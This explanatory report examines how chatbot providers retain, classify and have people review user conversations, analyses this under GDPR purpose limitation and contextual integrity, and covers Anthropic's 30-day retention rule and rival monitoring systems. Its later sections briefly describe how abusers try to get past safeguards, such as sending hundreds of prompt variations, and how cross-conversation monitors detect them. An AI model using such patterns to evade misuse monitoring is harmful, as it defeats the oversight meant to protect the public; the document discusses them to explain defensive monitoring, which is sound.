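# Keeping chatbot conversations to detect misuse, and the privacy of vulnerable users

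## What chatbot companies store, for how long, and who may read it

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot run on their makers' computers, so whatever a person types reaches the company, which usually keeps it. Users can then return to earlier chats, and developers can use the stored conversations to train new models. Companies can also use them to catch people who use a chatbot to plan violence or commit fraud. Automated systems scan conversations for misuse, and employees or contractors read some of them.

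The same records hold things that people would tell few others. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) cites a 2024 Deloitte survey in which 62% of American users of generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. It also cites a study by Malki and colleagues, which found that 76% of the British users studied lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. Keeping conversations for longer makes dangerous users easier to trace, but it also means that an employee, a court or a thief could read more of what ill or frightened users wrote.

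### The path of one message

A woman who has taken a second dose of her sleeping tablets by mistake might ask a chatbot late at night how many would be dangerous. The provider receives more than her words. Christakis says the data of such an exchange also includes the account and device identifiers, the IP address, the time, any uploaded file and whatever the chatbot's memory feature has saved about her. The provider saves her question and the chatbot's answer to her chat history.

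A classifier, an automated system that scores a conversation for a category such as violence or self-harm, also processes the message. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, runs classifiers in real time. It also condenses individual exchanges into summaries of a whole account, because some abuse, such as an automated influence campaign, shows only across many conversations. Detecting such abuse is much of the safety case for storage, because a company can block a single dangerous request without saving it but cannot look for a pattern in messages it has deleted.

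A provider may flag a conversation with a high score as a possible violation of its rules. It may then extend the retention period, the time it keeps the conversation on its own systems, and have staff or contractors read the conversation, which is called human review. In some cases the provider then makes a referral, reporting the user to the police or another outside body.

Reviewers also read chats that no classifier has flagged. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones for the models to learn from. Trained reviewers at Microsoft read some Copilot conversations for similar reasons, and the company lets outside research organisations examine logs, for example to learn how people phrase requests for extremist material. OpenAI has had contractors read chats to improve ChatGPT, in an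 effort called Project Lily.

If the woman deletes her chat, it vanishes from her screen at once. The provider's copy goes later, and in some cases much later.

### Five reasons for keeping a conversation

Companies keep conversations to provide chat history, monitor for abuse, research safety, train models and meet legal obligations. Each reason has its own retention period, and a single conversation can be kept for all five.

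Chat history is the stored record that users can see. OpenAI keeps a saved chat until the user deletes it, then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Archiving a chat does not change this, and deleting a chat does not delete files saved separately from it. Google and Microsoft delete chats after 18 months by default, but users can delete them sooner, and Google also lets users choose a different period.

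A provider may keep a separate record to monitor abuse. OpenAI says the abuse monitoring logs for its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the need to protect someone from harm requires it. Under its rules, Anthropic can keep a conversation for years if a classifier has flagged it.

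The limits are vaguest for safety research. Christakis found that Anthropic may use flagged conversations to improve its safety models and advance safety research even when the user has opted out of training. Anthropic also reserves the right, in *How long do you store my data?*, to anonymise or de-identify personal data for research and keep it "for longer", with no end date. De-identification removes names and other identifying details, but what remains may still identify someone.

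Anthropic may hold de-identified chats in its training systems for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but the data stay in training runs already under way and in models already trained.

A legal hold, which is a duty to preserve data for a lawsuit, has no fixed length and overrides ordinary deletion while it lasts. One affected OpenAI's users during The New York Times' case against the company.

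### One chat under Anthropic's rules

Anthropic publishes more exact retention periods than most of its competitors, so its consumer rules make a good worked example. Suppose the woman with the sleeping tablets wrote to Claude on 1 March 2026 and deleted the chat on 10 March.

Anthropic removes the deleted chat from its back-end systems within 30 days, by 9 April 2026, if no classifier flagged it and no other exception applies. If a classifier flagged it as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years, to about March 2028, and the classifier's scores for up to seven, to about March 2033. If the user had allowed training and left the chat undeleted, a de-identified copy could remain until about March 2031. Pressing the thumbs-down button under an answer starts a separate five-year retention period for the data attached to that feedback.

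The seven-year period is the longest on the list, and a flag triggers it. Christakis notes that the scores are numbers showing why the system flagged a chat, without the chat itself, and that Anthropic can use them to check whether a classifier has begun to flag chats more or less often. That is a sensible engineering reason to keep them, but a record that the woman's chat was flagged can still outlast the chat by five years.

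Anthropic keeps flagged text for up to two years and the training copy for up to five, but users have less control over the flagged text. They can turn training off, and deleting a chat ends the five-year period. For flagged text, Anthropic offers no similar way to opt out or end retention early. It also does not promise to de-identify that text, although Christakis reports that it unlinks chats from the user's ID before people review them.

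A flag may be wrong, but the long retention periods begin when Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat, whether or not a person has confirmed a breach. The company lists no shorter period for flags that a reviewer later rejects. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 chat in 10,000 breaks the rules, and that a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless chats. In a million chats, it would flag 95 real breaches and about 1,000 harmless chats, so more than nine flags in ten would be wrong. Anthropic's retention page gives no error rates, and the true share could be far lower. Wrong flags are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users, because someone asking which dose is dangerous or describing violence at home uses many of the words a classifier checks for.

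### How the other companies' consumer rules compare

Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and warns users not to enter confidential information that they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see".

Meta publishes the least definite terms. Its privacy policy, as recorded by ConductAtlas, a third-party tracker of company terms, sets no retention period. Meta decides "on a case-by-case basis" how long to keep data, and its grounds for keeping it include preventing harm and investigating possible violations. Meta states in *Privacy Matters* (2023) that both automated technology and people review interactions with its AI. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues found no clear way to opt out of training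 at Meta.

| Service | Saved chats | Temporary chats | After a training opt-out | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; longer for security or legal duties | Up to 30 days, for safety; no training | Chat history stays | Staff and contractors |
| Gemini (Google) | 18 months by default; options of 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours; no training | New chats stay out of the history and last 72 hours | Staff and contractors; reviewed chats last up to 3 years |
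| Copilot (Microsoft) | 18 months by default; the user can delete sooner | No training on chats by people who have not signed in | No training on future chats | Microsoft's reviewers and outside researchers; no opt-out |
| Meta AI (Meta) | No fixed period | Incognito Chat: no saved copy, by Meta's account | No clear opt-out as of May 2025 | Meta's reviewers, except in Incognito Chat |

Opting out of training does less than many users probably assume. At Google, a user who opts out also loses her chat history, because one setting, Keep Activity, controls both. OpenAI lets her keep the history, but Christakis notes that a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down can allow the entire conversation to be used for training, whatever the account setting. Opting out also does not end safety review. Google's reviewers may still read chats to protect "Google, our users, and the public" when Keep Activity is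 off or the chat is temporary. Microsoft says it does not let users opt out of human review because it needs people to investigate suspected breaches of its code of conduct.

Temporary chats are still stored, though for less time, with one possible exception. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announced Incognito Chat, which processes messages in a secure environment that Meta says it cannot enter. Meta does not save the conversation, and the messages disappear by default. Outsiders have to take part of this on trust, and TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) notes that the mechanism meant to let them verify the system has come under scrutiny. If it works as Meta describes, no employee can read the woman's question about her tablets or a plan for an attack.

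### Why businesses can avoid storage and consumers cannot

Business customers can ask for zero data retention (ZDR), which is stronger than a temporary chat because the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI offers ZDR for its API, subject to approval. It also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customers' content out of the abuse logs but still lets some product features store data. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API traffic within 30 days by default, and customers can negotiate a ZDR agreement. Without one, flagged business chats fall under the same two-year and seven-year periods as consumer chats.

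OpenAI's conditions suggest why it does not extend the offer to individuals. An approved customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its own users follow OpenAI's policies and for meeting any legal duty to moderate and report. A bank or a software company can sign such a contract, and OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement if the company does not meet its obligations. A person with a free account could vouch only for herself, and the people OpenAI most wants to catch would readily do the same.

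Abuse monitoring seems to be the reason OpenAI may keep temporary ChatGPT conversations. Companies can have other reasons to store conversations, since consumers want a chat history and the conversations are useful for training. But temporary conversations stay out of the history unless the user saves them and are not used for training, and OpenAI still reserves the right to keep them for up to 30 days for safety.

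Monitoring may not require a readable copy. Microsoft says abuse monitoring for its workplace product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, runs in real time without giving people or automated systems standing access to customers' data. OpenAI has a version of zero data retention (ZDR) with what it calls Private Safety Processing, in which automated safety checks continue while the customer controls the storage. Such methods weaken the claim that a company must choose between keeping conversations and ignoring misuse, but they do not show that the same design would work for hundreds of millions of individual accounts with no organisation responsible for them.

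Zero data retention (ZDR) has limits. Even when it is on, OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review. OpenAI can also, with written notice, withdraw a customer's ZDR for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and may then keep and read the content that its classifiers flag. Anthropic has gone further by applying a 30-day retention rule to its strongest models.

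Chatbot contracts with businesses also protect the business before the employee. Google lets administrators of its workplace version of Gemini choose how long to keep employees' conversations, including indefinitely. An employee who confides in the office chatbot may therefore have less control over the record than she would with a personal account.

### What researchers found in the policies

King and colleagues at Stanford University read documents published by six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to try to work out what the companies do with chats. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links to narrower policies, then opened new accounts to collect what users see during sign-up and in the settings. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, mainly against the principles of California's consumer privacy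 law, and a second team member checked each person's coding. They decided against using language models for this work because of errors.

By September 2025, when Anthropic switched to the practice, all six developers appeared to train on consumer chats by default. They usually did not train on business customers' data unless the customer opted in. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which paying organisations get privacy by default that consumers must seek out or cannot have.

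Their summary table lists three companies, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, as keeping chats indefinitely, but in the text they write that all six companies appear to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. The two statements are compatible if the table describes ordinary chats and the text describes exceptions. Chats can also be kept indefinitely for different reasons. A ChatGPT conversation can sit in the history for years because the user has not deleted it, while a copy held for a safety investigation is kept because the company wants it, and the user may not know that it exists.

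Anthropic's 30-day period can be misunderstood in a similar way. King and colleagues, and later Christakis, give 30 days as the retention period for users who have opted out of training. According to Anthropic's current page, the 30 days for a consumer chat start when the user deletes it. A user who opts out and deletes nothing could easily believe, wrongly, that their chats will be gone after 30 days.

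King and colleagues count this kind of difficulty among their findings. They needed six documents for OpenAI alone, and at nearly every company they found practices described in secondary pages but not in the main privacy policy. The documents also change quickly. In May 2025 Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training, but it now lists uploaded images and files among its training data, after steps to remove identifying details.

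Christakis, a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes, similarly compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using policies, help pages and screens captured between 1 and 23 February 2026. The study covers adults' text chats and excludes Copilot and Meta AI because they are part of larger platforms with their own data flows. All five providers reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Google gave a prominent warning about it. OpenAI, xAI (the maker of Grok) and DeepSeek disclosed no separate retention period for chats that people had reviewed.

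Christakis criticizes the companies for "structural opacity", without accusing them of abuse. A provider may state that people review a limited number of chats, but users can't find out whether theirs were among them. Christakis recommends telling users when a conversation goes to human review, where feasible, or at least giving them a log of who has had access and why. This would help users contest mistaken flags, which they can't do without knowing about them. But it would also alert the occasional user whom the company has good reason to investigate quietly, which is presumably one case where telling users isn't feasible.

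Both studies rely on what companies write, and neither tested what happens inside their systems. Rare evidence of actual practice comes from Business Insider, whose reporting King and colleagues cite. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told the reporters that they routinely saw information that identified users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material. Removing an account name gives limited protection when the conversation itself includes details such as the user's workplace, illness and children's names.

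Christakis' main proposal is a "Sealed Mode" for health and similar subjects. It would rule out training, advertising and random quality checks by human readers, and keep conversations only briefly. Encryption and secure hardware would restrict what employees can see, so users would depend less on the company's promises. Christakis acknowledges that people planning harm would use the mode too, but answers that the chatbot could refuse requests outside health, run narrow automated checks for emergencies such as an imminent suicide, and send a chat to a person only under strict and auditable criteria. This is reasonable, but a classifier would still have to decide whether the woman asking about her sleeping tablets had made a mistake with her dose or was in danger. If it raised a false alarm, a stranger would read her conversation, and if it missed a real emergency, she could be left without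 help.

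## Purpose limitation and contextual integrity as tests for stored conversations

Two tests can help decide when a company may let a stranger read a vulnerable user's conversation. Purpose limitation, a rule of European data protection law, requires companies to collect personal data for stated purposes and not to use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Regulators can fine companies that break this rule. Under contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting where someone shared the information. The theory has no legal force, but it helps explain why people object to some uses of their conversations that may well be lawful.

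### Purposes, grounds and storage under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 5(1)(b), reprinted in Clarip's *GDPR Article 5 (Full Text)*, allows companies to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from further processing it in ways incompatible with those purposes.

A company that collects messages in order to answer them, and later wants them for something else, is planning a secondary use. It can ask for consent or rely on a law that provides for the new use. Otherwise it has to show, under Article 6(4), that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The British data protection regulator, the ICO, lists five factors for this assessment:

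- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, including what the person would reasonably expect
- the nature of the data, in particular how sensitive they are
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes

Reading chats about medication to improve a chatbot's medical answers is clearly linked to the original purpose, but the data are sensitive and few users would expect this use. According to the legal commentary *Principles Relating to Processing*, the relevant expectations are those users had when the data were collected. A company therefore can't make a surprising use compatible with the original purpose just by announcing it afterwards.

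*Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* explains that Article 6(4) does not supply a legal ground for processing, so a company whose new use of data is compatible with the original purpose must still find one elsewhere. Before the GDPR, the joint body of EU regulators (the WP29) also wrote that a company could not justify an incompatible use by finding a new legal ground for it.

The most likely legal ground for abuse monitoring is legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f), which has a three-part test. The company first names a legitimate purpose, such as stopping fraud. It then shows that the processing is necessary, which it cannot do if less data or fewer readers would work as well. Finally, it weighs its interest against the user's interests and rights, which count for more if the user is a child.

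Health data have stricter protection. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing them unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests are not listed. The exceptions include explicit consent, care by professionals under a duty of secrecy, legal claims, and protecting the life of someone unable to consent. None of these fits abuse monitoring well. A company scans all conversations because it cannot know in advance which ones mention an illness, and if it relied on consent, a fraudster could refuse. A specific EU or national law could fill the gap.

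Under the storage limitation rule in Article 5(1)(e), a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this rule and purpose limitation in *Case C-77/21* (2022), about a company that had copied customers' records into a database for running tests and fixing errors. The court held that such copying can be compatible with the original purpose, but that the company may not keep the copy for longer than the tests and corrections take. By the same reasoning, a company that copies a chat for debugging should delete the copy once the bug is fixed, even if the original remains in the user's history.

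The GDPR treats reuse for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the company applies suitable safeguards. It also permits longer storage, but only if the company processes the data "solely" for research, archiving or statistics, according to the text quoted in PANELFIT's *Related articles and recitals*. Anthropic's right to keep de-identified data "for longer" for research may fit this exception, but a store of flagged chats used both for safety research and to enforce usage rules probably does not.

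### What the Digital Omnibus would change

None of these rules had changed by early December 2026. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records the Commission's statement that it did not intend to weaken protections. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) still described the package as a proposal on 17 November. A separate part of the package, which delays deadlines in the EU's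 AI Act, is already in force.

The Council's text would add Article 88bis, on AI, to the GDPR. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies could then rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system. Many already do so for training, but the practice is legally contested. On Cornelißen's reading, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of users, who could still object.

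The privacy group noyb reads the same article very differently. Its *AI* argues that the article rests on the assumption that a company's interest outweighs the user's, and that it would let companies use data people entered decades ago, including in chats. Which reading is right will depend on the final wording and the courts. The wording is far from settled, since Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April that the member states opposed such an article altogether.

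Even on noyb's reading, the article would supply a legal ground for processing, but a company would arguably still need to pass the compatibility test before reusing old chats. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a May draft from the Council of the EU, supports this view by stating that the GDPR's other requirements and principles still apply when a company relies on legitimate interests.

The Council wants a narrow exception for health data. Cornelißen reports that such data could remain in training material only incidentally, and that a company that found them would have to delete them or, if deletion is impossible, at least keep them out of the system's answers. The May draft explicitly excluded sensitive data that companies collect through users' prompts from this exception. If the final law keeps that exclusion, the exception will not cover most of what patients tell a chatbot. The same draft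 would recognise research by private companies as scientific research, but would require more than the company's own claim that it qualifies.

Outside readers might gain more freedom under the Council's text, because pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people in it. The GDPR would still apply to contractors who process data on a company's behalf, but it might not apply to an independent research organisation that receives chats without account names, provided that nothing in the chats identified the user.

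### The five parts of an information flow

Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity in a 2004 law review article. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists the five things the theory uses to describe any flow of information: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as in confidence, with consent, for payment or under legal compulsion.

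When a patient tells a doctor about an illness, the patient is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. If the doctor sells the information to the patient's employer, the information stays the same, but the recipient and the transmission principle change, and the sale breaks the norms of medicine. This harm is hard to explain with a theory that equates privacy with secrecy, because the patient had already told the doctor about the illness.

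Nissenbaum treats a break with existing norms as a strong but not decisive reason to object to a new practice. The practice can still be justified if it serves the aims of the setting better than the old norms did. In medicine, for example, where the aim is health, a practice that makes patients fear exposure can work against that aim because they tell their doctors less.

The company's stated purpose is not one of the five parts of contextual integrity, and this is the main difference from the GDPR. The two approaches overlap where the law takes account of the context of collection and the user's reasonable expectations.

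### One disclosure and five recipients

Suppose a man in France tells his therapist, "I have stopped taking my medication", and later types the same sentence to a chatbot. A classifier flags it as a possible sign of self-harm, and an abuse reviewer reads it. A contractor who rates the chatbot's answers also finds it in a sample of chats. A year later, a court orders the company to hand over a batch of conversations, including his, for a lawsuit that has nothing to do with him.

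| Recipient | Purpose limitation and related GDPR rules | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist | Passes | Passes |
| Chatbot | Passes on purpose; needs an Article 9 exception | Unclear |
| Abuse reviewer | Can pass on purpose; Article 9 is an obstacle | Fails for this sentence; could pass for a credible threat |
| Quality contractor | Doubtful | Fails without his agreement and removal of his identity |
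| Court | Can pass if EU or national law requires disclosure | Breaks the norms under which he wrote |

The therapist needs the information to treat the patient and owes him confidentiality, so purpose limitation and contextual integrity give the same answer. Therapists may break confidentiality when a patient poses a serious danger, but stopping medication would not normally be enough.

A chatbot company has to process a user's message to answer it, so purpose limitation doesn't prevent that processing, although Article 9 of the GDPR still requires something like explicit consent. Contextual integrity gives no clear answer about storing the message because people disagree about what a chatbot resembles. A user may write to it as they would speak to a therapist, and by that standard keeping the message on a company's servers for months is a breach, though the same storage would be ordinary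 for a search engine.

The tests give different results for the abuse reviewer. Under purpose limitation, if the company's privacy notice named abuse prevention before he wrote, the review serves an original purpose and needs no compatibility assessment. The company can then defend its review programme as a whole by arguing that reading flagged chats prevents suicides and attacks. Contextual integrity is applied to this particular flow of information, in which a stranger with no role in his care learns about his treatment although nothing he wrote suggests danger. A message describing a plan to kill someone would be different, since even a therapist might pass that on.

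The company cannot tell the two messages apart without examining both, but contextual integrity still gives it a reason to let software examine them first, to set a high threshold for involving a person, and to hide the user's identity until a reviewer has confirmed a danger. Purpose limitation also supports these measures, but mainly through the requirement of necessity, and usually only the company has the figures to show what is necessary.

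Under both tests, the quality contractor should probably be refused access. Improving answers is related to the original purpose, but health data are sensitive and, as Christakis found, few providers prominently warn users that people may read their chats. The company could also ask volunteers for chats or have staff write artificial ones, so it is harder to call his conversation necessary. The closest precedent in medicine is teaching students with patients' cases, normally with the patient's agreement or without the name. OpenAI's Project Lily raises the same issue.

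The court can override purpose limitation. Article 6(4) allows data to be reused for a new purpose under EU or national laws that are necessary and proportionate, and Article 9 has an exception for legal claims. An order from an American court is not such a law, so the company would need another justification for obeying it. Courts' own norms often require people to disclose what they would rather keep private, but many legal systems exempt what patients tell their therapists. The man has no comparable protection for what he told a chatbot, and he is not even a party to the case.

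The tests can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a user wrote that he had taken an overdose and did not want help. Most people would probably accept the company calling an ambulance, as they would if a therapist did. But Article 9's exception for protecting life applies only if he is unable to consent, so the company would need another exception or a national law to share his health data while he was conscious and refusing help.

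### How 300 ChatGPT users judged such flows

Tran and colleagues used contextual integrity to design a survey experiment. They recruited 300 American adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly and showed each of them 30 short scenarios about someone sharing their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random: the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, the type of conversation, whether the user had consented to the sharing or at least knew about it, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether a system had removed personal details. For example, an insurance company in China might receive chats about health in order to fight terrorism. Participants rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, on scales from 0 to 100.

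In a separate question, 82% of respondents classed chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered these conversations more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than phone calls. Many had confided in ChatGPT anyway, 47% of them about health or wellness and 27% for mental health support.

The researchers then estimated how much each detail moved the ratings:

| Change in the vignette | Appropriateness | Concern |
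|---|---|---|
| User did not know of the collection (instead of consenting in advance) | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| User knew but did not consent (instead of consenting in advance) | −0.37, not significant | +0.23, not significant |
| Chats not anonymous | −1.36 | +1.12, narrowly not significant |
| Personal details left in | −2.03 | +2.33 |
| Big technology company instead of a hospital | +1.28, not significant | +0.18, not significant |
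| Fighting terrorism instead of improving the user's experience | −1.41, not significant | +0.50, not significant |

Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details changed people's judgements of appropriateness. The recipient, the purpose, the type of conversation and the location had no detectable effect. One passage in the paper's text omits the removal of personal details from the factors that had an effect, but the results table and the abstract both include it.

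Participants in Tran and colleagues' study objected to secret collection, but asking their permission did not measurably improve ratings over telling them. This suggests that knowing about the collection mattered more than consent, which the paper emphasises. All the effects are small. If a US hospital received every conversation to improve the user's experience, with consent and both safeguards, the model predicts an appropriateness rating of about 41, compared with about 34 for secret collection without either safeguard. Both are below the neutral point of 50, so consent and the safeguards made sharing less objectionable but not acceptable to the average participant.

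If users dislike sharing data for counter-terrorism about as much as for advertising, a carefully specified purpose will do little to reassure them. Purpose limitation may still be a sound rule, because it restricts what a company may do with data whether or not users pay attention to purposes. The findings also support the GDPR's existing requirements for openness about collection and safeguards for the data.

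The evidence for contextual integrity is mixed. The details that mattered belong to the transmission principle, which is central to the theory, but the theory also predicts that the recipient and the type of information should matter. One explanation is that the analysis averages over combinations. People might approve of a hospital assessing mental health but disapprove of one personalising advertising, and these reactions would cancel out in the average for hospitals. Contextual integrity is a claim about such combinations, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their method could not isolate more complex flows. They also think they are more likely to have missed real effects than to have found false ones.

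The vignettes cover only part of the medication example. They include hospitals, government agencies and technology companies, but no therapist, court or abuse reviewer. Nobody in them is in immediate danger, so the responses can't show how people would judge a review that might prevent a death. The sample was American and overrepresented men, Democrats and graduates.

### Broad purposes and unsettled norms

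One objection to purpose limitation is that the company writes the purposes itself. A privacy notice that mentions "safety", "research" and "improving our services" covers almost anything a company might want to do with a chat. *Looking to Canada for input on the GDPR's data retention requirements*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), notes that the GDPR's text does not settle whether a company can add purposes in order to keep data longer.

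Purpose limitation requires a company's purposes to be specified and explicit, so a regulator can reject a vague one. But a company with good lawyers can list many purposes precisely and attach a retention period to each. The regulator must then rely mainly on the tests of necessity and balancing. To judge whether two years of storage is necessary for abuse monitoring, it would have to know how often reviewers use chats older than, say, three months, and how many flags turn out to be wrong. Regulators can demand these figures, which users cannot easily get.

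Contextual integrity has a different problem, because chatbots are too new to have settled norms. Nissenbaum's approach is to start from the nearest established setting and then consider what the new one is for. This narrows the disagreement about the man's message but doesn't end it. People bring health questions to a chatbot to get help, whether it resembles a therapist or a search engine, and a practice that frightens them out of asking works against that aim. But a practice that catches someone planning a murder serves an aim that most people also share, and the theory has no formula for weighing the two aims.

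Providers may also create new norms by reading chats for so long that users get used to it and the practice seems normal. The GDPR is vulnerable to the same drift, because reasonable expectations count in both the compatibility assessment and the balancing of interests. Asking users what they accept could partly address this problem. In a survey by Tran and colleagues, participants on average doubted that their chats would stay private but still rated sharing them as inappropriate. Regulators should therefore not infer what users accept from what they have learned to expect.

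## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models

In June 2026 Anthropic told its business customers that it would keep everything they sent to its strongest models for 30 days, even if they had a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. Within three months it had offered some of them a way to avoid this. Anthropic gave unusually detailed reasons for keeping conversations. Its rival OpenAI accepted most of those reasons but rejected the conclusion.

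### From the June rule to the November beta

The rule took effect on 9 June and applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic classed both as "covered models", which are so much more capable than earlier ones, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, that misuse would be more dangerous. The two share an underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology, and is open to all customers, while only approved partners can use Mythos.

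According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company automatically deletes prompts and outputs after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), whether they bought Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They could keep ZDR for older models but had to turn on retention to use the new ones. The research firm Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that using the new models voided a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

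By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log they could not alter recorded every access. Forrester reports that Anthropic also promised not to train new models on the data or use it for anything except safety. According to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*, flagged material could be kept for up to two years. The same limit applies to flagged consumer chats.

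Many customers still objected. CX Today reported that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms. Willing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing their data would violate the GDPR and other privacy rules. This overstates the GDPR's restrictions, since it allows a company to store personal data for as long as a legitimate purpose requires. But a bank that lets a new company hold its data has to notify its customers and update contracts, and some banks had promised their clients more than the law requires.

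In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule.

OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule. On 19 August it published *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for misuse across related conversations without showing them to OpenAI's staff. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

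Anthropic changed this policy on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system (EFS) in which customers store the data and Anthropic's software monitors it. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR. Willing's headline describes the change as dropping the retention requirement. The Stack reports more precisely that customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, but can do so in their own cloud accounts.

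By early December 2026 businesses could use both systems, though neither was fully rolled out. OpenAI began releasing PSP to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* by the consultancy Convective. EFS was in public beta by 24 November, when Kovacs (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists four supported platforms: Anthropic's own developer platform, the version of that platform on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Microsoft Foundry is to follow. Claude Enterprise, which Anthropic had named in September, is not on the list.

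The 30-day rule remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies it to six models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November. The temporary ZDR offer now extends to Fable 5.2 but not to any version of Mythos.

### The argument for storage

Anthropic argues that some misuse can be detected only by comparing many requests, which requires storing them. It concluded in June that it had to keep conversations itself.

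Some misuse shows only across several requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student or a security professional might ask either question, but together they could point to a planned break-in. Anthropic mentions people who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards, and espionage or extortion campaigns that become visible only over many requests. It also mentions thieves who use a customer's stolen login. Their requests may look ordinary one at a time but differ from the customer's usual behavior.

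OpenAI accepts this part of the argument, although denying it would have been an easy way to appeal to Anthropic's unhappy customers. Its existing checks for zero data retention (ZDR) customers examine each interaction separately, and it says they miss some serious risks.

The claim about storage is true only in a weaker form than Anthropic needs. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it stores something. It can store much less than the text, however. To catch a person who keeps rewording a refused request, a company could count the refusals on each account, or store a numerical fingerprint of each request to measure how similar it is to others.

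Keeping the full text of conversations helps most when a company does not know in advance what to look for. If investigators learn of a new attack method in October, they can search September's conversations for it only if the company kept them. Scores from September's classifiers might be useless, because nobody had yet built one for that method. A reviewer with the text can also see that a flag was wrong, which is difficult to do from a score.

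Even if a company needs the full text, the AI provider doesn't necessarily have to store it or let its staff read it. Software can compare conversations on a customer's servers if the customer gives it access. In September, Anthropic took a position close to this. It still maintained that detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time", but it no longer insisted on holding the data itself or having its own employees review it.

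Anthropic sees a use for human reviewers, who can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Many customers replied that the reviewer should be one of their own employees, since strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Internal review works well when the customer is the victim. A bank has good reason to investigate if someone steals its login or its AI agent breaks into a database.

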